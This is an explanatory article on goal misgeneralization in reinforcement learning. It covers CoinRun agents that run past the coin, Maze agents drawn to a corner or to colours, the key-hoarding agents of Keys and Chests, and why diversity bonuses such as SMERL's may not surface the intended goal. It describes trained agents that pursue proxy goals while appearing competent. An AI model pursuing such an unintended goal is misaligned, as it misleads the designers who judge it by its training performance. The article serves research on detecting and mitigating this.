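# Diversity-seeking reinforcement learning on goal misgeneralization testbeds

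## Two goals that earn the same training reward

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. It can occur even when the designer rewards the right thing, because the training environment may contain a second goal, called a proxy goal, that earns the same reward. One family of remedies produces several solutions that all succeed in training but behave differently elsewhere, so that someone can pick out the intended one. Diversity-seeking reinforcement learning does this by rewarding a set of policies for behaving differently from one another while each still does the task. Related methods instead learn several different guesses about the reward. Researchers test these remedies on simple video games, where they know both goals in advance.

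In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives numbers as reward. At each step it observes something of the environment's current state and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that links the two, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for slightly less. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $R$, the expected return is

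$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. Training shifts the network towards actions that led to higher returns. Nobody tells the agent what the reward is for. It gets the numbers, and any goal that fits the numbers is one its behaviour might come to serve.

### CoinRun and Maze

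*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin. The episode ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on its character. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, and the discount factor is 0.999, so even a coin collected at step 500 keeps about 61% of its value.

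A program generates each CoinRun level from a seed number, so the supply is practically endless. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) made CoinRun the first of the 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark. The hazards in that version are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. To stop agents from memorising levels, the generator varies the number and type of platform sections and the placement of crates and obstacles. In the original CoinRun experiments, agents trained on 100 levels solved about 99% of those levels and about 67% of new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the better of two network designs solved about 98% of both training and new levels.

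Despite all that variety, the coin's position stayed constant. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when it changes. They trained agents on fixed-coin levels, where the coin always sits at the right-hand end next to a wall, and tested them on random-coin levels, where it can be anywhere the character can reach.

A fixed-coin level might have a saw near the start, a chasm halfway and the coin against the end wall. A policy that aims for the coin jumps the saw, clears the chasm and collects its reward by touching the coin. A policy that aims for the right-hand end does the same, because the coin is at that end. The two episodes can match frame for frame. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, and the two policies would have identical records across all of them.

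If the coin is instead on a ledge above the saw, the coin-seeker climbs up, takes it and finishes within a few dozen steps. The right-goer passes underneath, clears the chasm as skilfully as before and reaches a wall with no coin beside it. It earns no reward, and the episode continues until the agent dies or reaches the time limit. One such level is enough to tell the policies apart. A random-coin level doesn't distinguish them if the coin lands on ground that every runner has to cross, because the right-goer picks it up in passing.

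Other goals besides "go right" fit the fixed-coin levels. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent heading for a tall, left-facing wall would do equally well there.

Langosco and colleagues' second testbed has the same structure. In the Procgen game Maze, the player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right to find the only piece of cheese, in mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The original game places the cheese randomly. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner during training and placed it randomly again during testing. The intended goal is then "get the cheese" and the proxy is "go to the upper right corner". Maze is easier to interpret in one respect, because it has no saws or monsters that could have killed a mouse on its way to the cheese.

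### A wrong goal or a loss of skill

The paper on which much of the later argument turns, by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, gives a compact definition. Write $R$ for the true reward, $R'$ for some other reward function, $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ for the set of test environments. Let $\pi^R$ be a policy that maximises expected reward under $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is an $R'$ such that

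$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \quad\text{and}\quad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

In training, the agent behaves like something that maximises $R'$, and this is also how a maximiser of $R$ would behave. In the test environments it still behaves like a maximiser of $R'$, and a maximiser of $R$ would now do something else. For CoinRun, $R$ is 1 when the agent first gets the coin and $R'$ is 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. $\mathcal{E}$ holds the fixed-coin levels, $\mathcal{E}'$ the random-coin ones. (Langosco and colleagues set the coin's value at 10 instead of 1, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

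This differs from an ordinary loss of competence, which Langosco and colleagues illustrate in slides on their paper by changing the contrast of the image the CoinRun agent receives. If an agent stumbles because it can no longer make out the screen, it has lost its skill, and its failure gives no evidence of what it was aiming for. An agent that dodges every monster and then ignores the coin is still competent.

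The compact definition leaves the sign $\approx$ vague, and real agents never match any maximiser exactly. Langosco and colleagues offer a more exact test. They compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what an agent did. On one, the behaviour came from an agent pursuing some goal; on the other it came from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without any goal. Each explanation is an average over many candidates, weighted by a prior:

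$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its trajectories.

They checked the test on a 20 by 20 grid with scripted walkers. One walked straight to where the goal used to be. Another had memorised a single route and wandered at random until it reached that route. The test gave the first a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed and the second about 0.07. A third walker, which went to the goal wherever it was, also scored 0.9999, so telling a wrong goal from the right one also requires checking for low reward. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun researchers have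 to watch agents and count coins instead.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the model must be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, in the sense that a little further tuning would get it to do so. An agent that could not pick up a coin from a ledge has a capability problem, whatever goal it seems to have. The paper also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the designer's reward is itself mistaken. In CoinRun the reward is correct, because the agent receives it for getting the coin and not for reaching the end of the level, but the two always happen together in the training levels.

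Whether a given level can make that difference matter is something Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define precisely. A level $\theta$ does not distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R'}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

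A level distinguishes the true goal from a proxy, by a margin $C$, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. The definition is deliberately one-way because what matters is whether training on the level ever discourages pursuit of the proxy. Goal misgeneralization becomes a risk when the share of distinguishing levels is close to zero in training ($\alpha$) and close to one in deployment ($\beta$). Fixed-coin training is the extreme case, with $\alpha = 0$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume for their remedy that the designer can train on distinguishing levels with a reliable reward, and they note that other assumptions may be necessary when no such level is accessible before deployment.

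### More than one answer fits the data

This is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. If we know only that $x + y = 10$, the values could be 3 and 7 or 9 and 1, and checking the sum again won't tell us which. Similarly, testing an agent on thousands of new fixed-coin levels shows that it can play but not which goal it has. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose differences that ordinary testing misses. Random-coin levels would be a stress test for this agent.

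In an underspecified problem, the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to reach some solutions sooner than others, determines which solution it learns. D'Amour and colleagues found that the result can vary between training runs, with networks that differed only in their random seed behaving differently under stress tests. Results vary less in the testbeds here, where Langosco and colleagues report that their agents consistently pursued the proxy across seeds. Training the same agent ten times is therefore a poor way to get one that pursues the coin.

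*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the corresponding point about image classifiers. Training an ensemble (several networks on the same data) does not produce diverse solutions, because the networks tend to learn the same simple functions. Suppose all the training photographs of cows show grass and all those of camels show sand. A classifier could then label every training photograph correctly using either the animal or the background. The method first trains several classifiers that match the labels on the training photographs but give differing answers on a second, unlabelled set, which includes photographs that break this pattern. Someone then labels a photograph on which the classifiers disagree, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the classifier that got it right.

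The second stage needs information from outside the training set. Lee and colleagues define the $\varepsilon$-optimal set as all the functions whose error on the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, any two members give nearly identical answers on that distribution, so those answers cannot be used to choose between them. But the amount of outside information can be small. In image and text tasks where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, Lee and colleagues' method with 4 labels from the new conditions beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Instead of using new labels, a person could also check whether each classifier relies on the animal or the sand in the picture.

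Shah and colleagues mention a variant that involves keeping every function that fits the training data, instead of choosing one, and deferring to a human whenever the functions disagree. They warn that the system may hardly act at all if it acts only on unanimous agreement, and that if it takes a weighted average, the result depends heavily on the prior.

In CoinRun, the fixed-coin levels correspond to the labelled photographs, and the random-coin levels, which the agent may explore without receiving any reward, correspond to the unlabelled ones. A coin left behind on a ledge is the equivalent of the cow in the desert. The differing solutions can be policies or reward hypotheses, which are learned reward functions that fit the training rewards and may disagree elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues used reward hypotheses in their algorithm ACE, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had applied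 diversification to reinforcement learning before.

Whether the idea works depends on three questions. The first is whether training can find both goals, since two policies can differ in many ways, such as when they jump or how long they pause, and still both head for the wall. The second is how someone then chooses between the candidates, and how much that person must already know about the situations where the two goals lead to different behavior. The third is how to tell whether the choice worked, since an agent that only ever runs right will still run into some of the coins on random-coin levels.

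## What ordinary agents learn on these testbeds

Diversity-seeking methods try to improve on the results of agents whose training did not reward them for differing from one another. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent separately with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each agent has an image-processing network that feeds two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of the current state, which is the return still to come. During training, PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. After training, only the actor determines the agent's moves, so the critic can be badly wrong without affecting play.

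Each agent trained for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Except in one series that varied the training levels, the agents saw no altered levels before the test.

### Running past the coin

On levels where the coin was placed at random, the CoinRun agent avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. Reaching the end without the coin was most common when the coin's position was fixed in every training level, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it.

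In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early online account of the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) suggest that an agent rewarded for getting the coin learns to go right because that policy is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to move as far right as it can. A coin-seeking agent has to find the coin in the image and steer toward it, which brings no extra reward on fixed-coin levels.

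Other teams got the same behaviour from agents they trained themselves. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, which the original agents lacked. They trained agents with 10 random seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agents typically ran past it to the end. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected coins by accident. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained for comparison with ACE got stuck in some levels, jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent.

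jbkjr and Langosco also took a CoinRun agent that another team had published for an interpretability study and ran it on levels with a moved coin. It too went right and ignored the coin unless it ran into it. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of that study, pointed out in a comment that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun while the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the coin's position was not the only change. He still had no doubt that "trying to get to the end of the level" was the best description of the agent.

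Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across seeds in all their experiments, though they don't say how many seeds they used. The seed sets the network's starting weights and other random choices in training, so changing it is the easiest way to get variety. The strongest evidence that this doesn't help in CoinRun is Shah and colleagues' replication with ten seeds, but ten is a small number. If one run in ten produced a coin-seeker, ten runs would contain none about 35% of the time. Shah and colleagues also report averages over the ten, which could hide a single exception, though several coin-seekers would have produced a clear difference between the results with the visible and invisible coin.

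For each seed, they kept the version of the network that scored best during training. This could not favour agents that seek the coin, because both goals earn the same training score.

### The critic and the wall

A policy's goal can be inferred only from its behaviour, but the critic assigns a value to every state, so Langosco and colleagues could test what raised that value. A critic that tracked the coin would give a higher value when a coin came into view and a clearly lower one beside an end wall with no coin. They took 950 images from CoinRun levels, grouped them by stage of the level and whether a coin was visible, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The value was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

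The coin may still have some effect on the critic, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledged. They also computed which pixels the critic's value estimate was most sensitive to, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco traced the value through a single test episode, they thought it plausible that the critic reacted to the coin, but the value rose far more as the agent neared the right-hand wall.

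High critic value near the end of a level could mean "far right is good" or "the wall is good". To separate these, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept going right and passed through. If those trials were independent, the true rate of exceptions is unlikely to be above about 2.6%. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and then fell as the actor kept moving right.

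The actor's goal is best described as "go right" and the critic's as "be at the wall". Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to different inductive biases in the actor and critic. The training levels never penalised either goal, since the coin ended each episode before the agent could get past the wall. On those levels, seeing the wall was a good sign that reward was near, and pressing right was a good way to get it.

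Langosco and colleagues also conclude that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every state. Someone who tries to identify an agent's goal from its critic can therefore get the wrong answer. In this case, that person would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Maze I: corner or cheese

When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese out of its training corner, the Maze agent ignored it and went to the corner anyway.

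Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly in a square region at the upper right, making the region larger for each successive agent. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer earned full reward in the larger regions. The researchers found this somewhat surprising.

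Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied 15 of these trained networks, one for each region size from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15. The networks from the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the upper right area. The study focused on the network from the 5 by 5 region. They ran it on random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others it headed for the corner, or sometimes for neither.

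A simple statistical model predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the walking and straight-line distances from the splitting point to the cheese. The agent tended to go to cheese that was close by. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context.

They backed this up by looking inside the network, where 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through track the location of the cheese. By changing a single number in one of those channels, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. The network therefore contained a working mechanism for finding cheese, even though the agent often went elsewhere. The agent's goal is hard to describe as either the intended one or the proxy, but a method that sorts agents into those two categories would have to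 pick one.

### Maze II: colour or shape

In CoinRun and Maze I, a visual feature competes with a position. Langosco and colleagues' second Maze experiment instead tests color against shape. They trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get to the gem. The training reward is consistent with both seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so whether the agent misgeneralized depends on which goal the designer intended.

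Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the preference over several seeds and looked for its cause. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The two objects were also slightly different shades of yellow. They built a simpler 5 by 5 maze with redrawn objects in pure colours, which cut a training run from 40 hours on a GPU to 40 minutes and made it practical to train 100 agents that differed only in their seed.

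Most of the 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, while others trained the same way chose the gem. Most agents in both tests still navigated well, so the seed had changed which object they pursued without reducing their skill much.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way the network receives images, as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the green grid or only the red grid. In the green grid, a green line looks just like the agent's goal. In the red grid, a green line is much less noticeable and the yellow gem stands out. With a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red and a green line. An agent's choice there predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red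 line reasonably well ($R^2 = 0.56$, so a little over half of the variation), but with exceptions that the colour-grid explanation does not cover.

This matters for anyone who plans to choose between candidate agents by watching them. An agent that picks the green line over the yellow gem may have learned to seek green rather than lines, so someone who wants a line-seeker could choose it by mistake. A test with a red line would distinguish the two, but the person choosing would have to think of running it.

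In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in 8 by 8 mazes, some with one goal throughout and others with a second goal after the first. They then tested every agent on 276 different pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of Maze II. Agents that had switched goals still favoured features of the first one, and reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences a lot. The agents chose consistently, although their training had not required it. A single score per object predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

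### Keys and Chests: a proxy that is only useful

In the testbeds described so far, the proxy fits the training reward perfectly or almost perfectly. The fit is looser in Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from the Procgen game Heist. The agent moves through a maze and collects keys, each of which opens one chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. There are twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in testing.

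In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, each key opens one chest, so the agent needs all 3 keys to get the most reward. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, a fourth key is useless, and fetching it delays the reward, which discounting makes slightly less valuable.

Agents trained in the first setting went out of their way to collect all the keys in the second before opening the last chest. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, and suggest that agents learn this goal partly because they encounter keys more often than rewards. A commenter on the 2021 post wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would describe it equally well.

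Collecting keys is useful in training but not equivalent to opening chests. An agent that gathered every key and then stood still would satisfy the pure proxy but earn little or no reward. By the definition from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the training mazes therefore distinguish the pure proxy from the true goal, and training discourages the pure proxy. Agents instead learn a mixture of the two that performs well while chests are plentiful.

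The difference between CoinRun and Keys and Chests affects which remedies could work. In CoinRun, a reward function for reaching the end of the level fits every training reward, but in Keys and Chests, a reward function for collecting keys does not fit, because the agent is rewarded when it opens a chest. A method that looks for several reward functions consistent with the data might therefore never find the key-collecting one, even though it comes close to describing the agent's behaviour. The ambiguity in Keys and Chests is about which policies do well enough in training, and the reward data alone would be enough to identify opening chests as the goal.

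### How many goals fit

In CoinRun, changing the seed did not produce a coin-seeker in any reported run. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, it changed which of two colour grids agents relied on, and relying on either grid does not amount to recognising a line. Rare exceptions may exist. Of the 512 maze agents they trained to find a white line, one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. Nobody knows whether about one in 500 CoinRun agents would similarly learn to seek the coin. Training 500 agents to find out would take about 15,000 hours of computing, at 30 hours a run.

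At least four goals fit the fixed-coin levels, and they come apart in different tests.

| Goal | Coin beside the end wall | Coin on a ledge halfway | Coin on a ledge, and an end wall the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Gets the coin | Climbs to the ledge | Climbs to the ledge |
| Go right | Gets the coin | Runs to the wall and keeps pushing | Passes through the wall |
| Reach the end wall | Gets the coin | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
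| Reach the coin's usual place | Gets the coin | Stops beside the wall | Stops beside the wall |

The actor in Langosco and colleagues' agent matches the goal "go right". The critic fits both "reach the end wall" and "reach the coin's usual place". Separating these two would take another test, such as putting a wall in the middle of a level.

A method that returns two solutions assumes that the unlabelled levels reveal only one important disagreement. Random-coin levels with solid walls come close to satisfying this, because the three proxies lead to nearly the same behaviour there and only the coin-seeker behaves differently. If the unlabelled levels also had walls that the agent could pass through, "go right" and "reach the end wall" would be a valid pair, because they agree in training and disagree on the new levels, but neither gets the coin.

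## Why asking for different policies may not yield different goals

Since changing the random seed has not produced a coin-seeker in CoinRun, a more direct approach is to reward a set of policies for behaving differently from one another. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces an algorithm that does this, called SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning). Its purpose is robustness, meaning that at least one policy in the set still works when the environment changes. The paper compares this to knowing several paths through a forest in case the shortest one is blocked.

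### How SMERL pays for difference

SMERL trains one network to act as several policies. The network receives an extra input, a latent code $z$, which is a label such as a number from 1 to 5. The algorithm picks $z$ uniformly at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. Each value of $z$ gives a separate policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, usually called a skill.

A second network, the discriminator $q(z \mid s)$, receives a state and estimates how likely it is that each skill led there. For each state it visits, the agent can earn a bonus of

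$$\tilde{r} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $z$ is the skill in use and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking it. With five skills, $p(z)$ is 1/5. If the state gives no clue about the skill, the best estimate is also 1/5 and the bonus is 0. If the discriminator is certain and correct, the bonus is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. On average, the bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and skills, which measures how much a state reveals about the skill that reached it.

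The bonus comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, who trained simulated robots on it with no task reward at all. The robots learned to run, hop and flip, but nothing made any particular skill useful. SMERL ties the bonus to a task:

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(\pi) \geq R^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\tilde{r}.$$

$r$ is the task reward, $R(\pi)$ is the policy's return, and $R^*$ is the best achievable return, which Kumar and colleagues estimate by first training an ordinary agent. The bracketed term equals 1 when the return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the bonus's weight. A skill receives only the task reward until its return comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best, after which SMERL also rewards it for differing from the other skills.

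Someone then has to pick a skill for the changed environment. SMERL runs each skill there for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. With five skills, this takes five episodes of reward information, which Armstrong and colleagues withheld from ACE.

### Robots with obstacles and failing motors

Kumar and colleagues used SMERL to train six skills to move a point from one corner of a square arena to a goal near the opposite corner. The skills took clearly different paths, while nearly all runs from six policies trained without SMERL's diversity bonus followed a straight line to the goal.

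They then trained three simulated robots, each in one unaltered environment. A cheetah-like robot had to reach a target position, and a walker and a hopper had to move forward at a set speed. In the tests, they added an obstacle, pushed one joint for a few time steps, or switched off some of the motors, with increasing severity. They compared SMERL's five skills with one ordinary policy, five policies trained without the bonus, and five that received the bonus regardless of their return. They also compared them with a method that trains a robot against an adversary that pushes it.

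Averaged over three seeds, SMERL was at least as robust as either one or five ordinary policies in all nine combinations of robot and disturbance. Five ordinary policies also beat a single one in eight of the nine, so some of the benefit comes from having five tries. The unconditional bonus did no better than SMERL except on the walker, mainly when its motors failed. When the disturbances were large, every method failed on most of the tests.

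Kumar and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ by trying several values, with a single seed, on the cheetah with a low obstacle, which was also one of the test conditions. They report that robustness is sensitive to $\varepsilon$. This tuning probably inflates SMERL's results on the cheetah a little, though they chose the weight of the unconditional bonus in the same way.

The results for individual skills are relevant to CoinRun. The cheetah's reward is minus its distance from the target, so returns are negative and closer to zero is better. In one set of five skills, the best one on the undisturbed cheetah had a return of −72.3. Under a push of strength 300, the same skill was second worst at −424.1, while another had −222.7. A good training return was therefore not enough to pick the right skill for the new conditions. One of the five had a return of only −133.1 on the undisturbed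 cheetah, so withholding the bonus from weak skills does not guarantee that every skill will be near the best.

None of these tests moved the goal. An obstacle changed how the cheetah could reach the target, but the target stayed where it was.

### Which changes the theorem covers

Kumar and colleagues also define the changes that SMERL should withstand. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the training environment, $\mathcal{M}'$ a changed one, and $\pi^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ and $\pi^*_{\mathcal{M}'}$ the best policies for each. The changed environment belongs to the class if

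$$R_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi^*_{\mathcal{M}}) - R_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi^*_{\mathcal{M}'}) \leq \varepsilon$$

and if $\pi^*_{\mathcal{M}'}$ produces the same trajectories in both environments. In other words, the best policy for the new conditions must already have been nearly the best in training, and it must behave in the same way in both places. A blocked path qualifies if the detour is only slightly longer, because a policy can take the detour whether or not anything blocks the shortest route.

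The SMERL paper proves that every deterministic policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in training is the best policy for some environment in the class it considers. A set containing all those policies would therefore contain a best policy for every environment in the class. The proof that SMERL's objective yields this set assumes at least as many latent codes as there are near-optimal policies, but the experiments used five or six codes.

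Moving CoinRun's coin to a ledge creates a level outside the class. If the agent can't see the coin, a policy amounts to a fixed route. The best route on the new level goes to the ledge and stops, which earns nothing on the training level and breaks the condition on returns. If the agent can see the coin, as it can in CoinRun, the best policy on the new level is to go wherever the coin is. That policy is also optimal on the training level but takes a different route there, which breaks the condition on trajectories.

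SMERL might still get the coin on a particular level if one of its skills happens to run over the ledge on its way to the end. That skill would then be selected in the rewarded trials. On the next level, where the coin is somewhere else, another skill might do better. The user would have to repeat the trials on every level, because the set contains several routes and perhaps no policy that looks for the coin.

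### A ten-column level

A toy level, invented for illustration, shows how the bonus affects the two goals. The floor has ten columns, with a ledge above column 4. The character starts in column 1 and moves one column to the right at a time, either along the floor or in a low hop that passes under the ledge. From column 3, it can also climb onto the ledge and then drop down to column 5. There are two equally likely skills, so $p(z) = 1/2$.

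With the coin in column 10, let one skill be a coin-seeker and the other a right-goer, and let both walk. They visit the same ten states in the same order. No discriminator can do better than a guess of 1/2, so the bonus at every step is

$$\ln \tfrac{1}{2} - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

Now suppose both skills go right, but one hops at column 3 and the other at column 7. In those two columns, one character is in the air and the other is on the floor, so the discriminator can identify the skill with certainty. Each skill then earns a reward of $\ln 1 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2$, about 0.69, at each of the two columns. If one skill hops all the way and the other always walks, they differ in all eight columns between the start and the coin, and each earns about 5.5 per episode.

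The bonus therefore gives a large reward for differences in jumping and none for differences in goals. Skills could have different goals, since a coin-seeker that jumps at column 3 and a right-goer that jumps at column 7 would earn the same bonus as two right-goers that jump at those columns. But the bonus doesn't encourage this, so each skill's goal still depends on the inductive bias that makes ordinary agents go right.

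Policies can differ in many ways that are irrelevant to their goals. Walking or hopping through each of the eight middle columns gives $2^8 = 256$ routes to the coin, even without the ledge. In the real game, with a discount factor of 0.999, a skill that reaches the coin 105 steps late still earns about 90% of the best return, so a 10% tolerance would allow many unnecessary jumps.

Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They therefore make each skill act as randomly as possible while keeping it recognisable, which pushes skills apart. If a skill hops at random, a single hop can't identify it. SMERL also rewards randomness, so its skills might instead settle on routes over and under the ledge. Those routes are further apart, but two policies that both have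 the goal of going right could take them.

According to *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024), skills trained with a diversity bonus often differ only in tiny numerical ways, which neural networks can easily detect. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) describes a related failure in which agents that maximise mutual information often learn "static" skills that cover little ground, because mutual information does not increase with the distance a skill travels.

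### Putting the coin on the ledge

Suppose we move the toy level's coin to the ledge, so that the goals lead to different behavior, and let the skills explore without reward. As in the ordinary game, the episode ends when the character touches the coin. The table shows what each skill in the pair earns when the right-goer walks to column 10, for each of three behaviors by the other skill.

| What the other skill does | Its bonus per episode | The right-goer's bonus per episode |
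|---|---|---|
| Climbs to the ledge to get the coin | 0.69 | 4.85 |
| Climbs to the ledge at column 4 on every level | 0.69 | 4.85 |
| Stands in column 2 for 99 steps | 67.6 | 1.6 |

The coin-seeker and the right-goer now visit different states, so the bonus rewards the difference between their goals. But it rewards a skill that always climbs at column 4 as much as the coin-seeker, because the two behave identically on this level. On a level with the coin elsewhere, that skill would miss the coin.

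A skill that stands still earns far more diversity reward than one that goes right or one that seeks the coin. The right-goer passes through column 2 once, so 99 of every 100 visits to that column come from the idle skill, which earns about 0.68 per visit. The coin-seeker earns little because getting the coin ends its episode.

In training, SMERL's return condition would rule out the idle skill, which never reaches a coin. Unlabelled levels have no rewards, so nobody can compute the return there. Checking the condition only on fixed-coin levels doesn't solve the problem, because the network's input shows where the coin is. A skill could run to the coin when the coin is at the right-hand end and stand still when it is on a ledge. Anyone who could check the condition on unlabelled levels would have a reward signal there and could train on it.

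### Measuring how far apart two policies are

Another response is to change the measure of difference. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) finds that policies that look the same to a person can score as highly diverse. Its example is a football game in which an idle backfield player moves at random. A measure based on actions counts this as a new strategy, although the attack is unchanged.

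Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent that crosses a 5 by 5 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two of its policies move along the diagonal and a third follows the edge. A person would call the two diagonal policies similar, but one action-based measure put the difference between them at 1/2 and the difference between a diagonal policy and the edge policy at only 1/8. A measure based on the distance between visited states put these differences at 5.7 and 11.3, which matches the human judgement. In a football scenario with three attackers and one defender, their algorithm used a distance-based measure and found six strategies that people could recognise.

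Rewarding distance between policies would help in the toy level because a hop would add little distance. It cannot help on fixed-coin levels, where the walking coin-seeker and right-goer are always in the same place. On the unlabelled level, the coin-seeker finishes six columns away from the right-goer, but the useless skill that stands in column 2 finishes farthest away, at eight columns.

*DGPO* (2022), another method for finding diverse strategies, scores diversity partly using expert knowledge of which features matter, such as the agents' positions. The same approach in CoinRun could compare policies by how close they get to the coin. That would probably work, but the designer would have to know beforehand that the coin is the relevant feature, and would therefore be giving the algorithm most of the answer.

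### What training rewards can never settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that part of the problem lies in the data, though the particular bonus may also contribute. They ask which reward functions remain possible after a learner has seen unlimited data of a given kind. If more than one remains, the reward function is partially identifiable.

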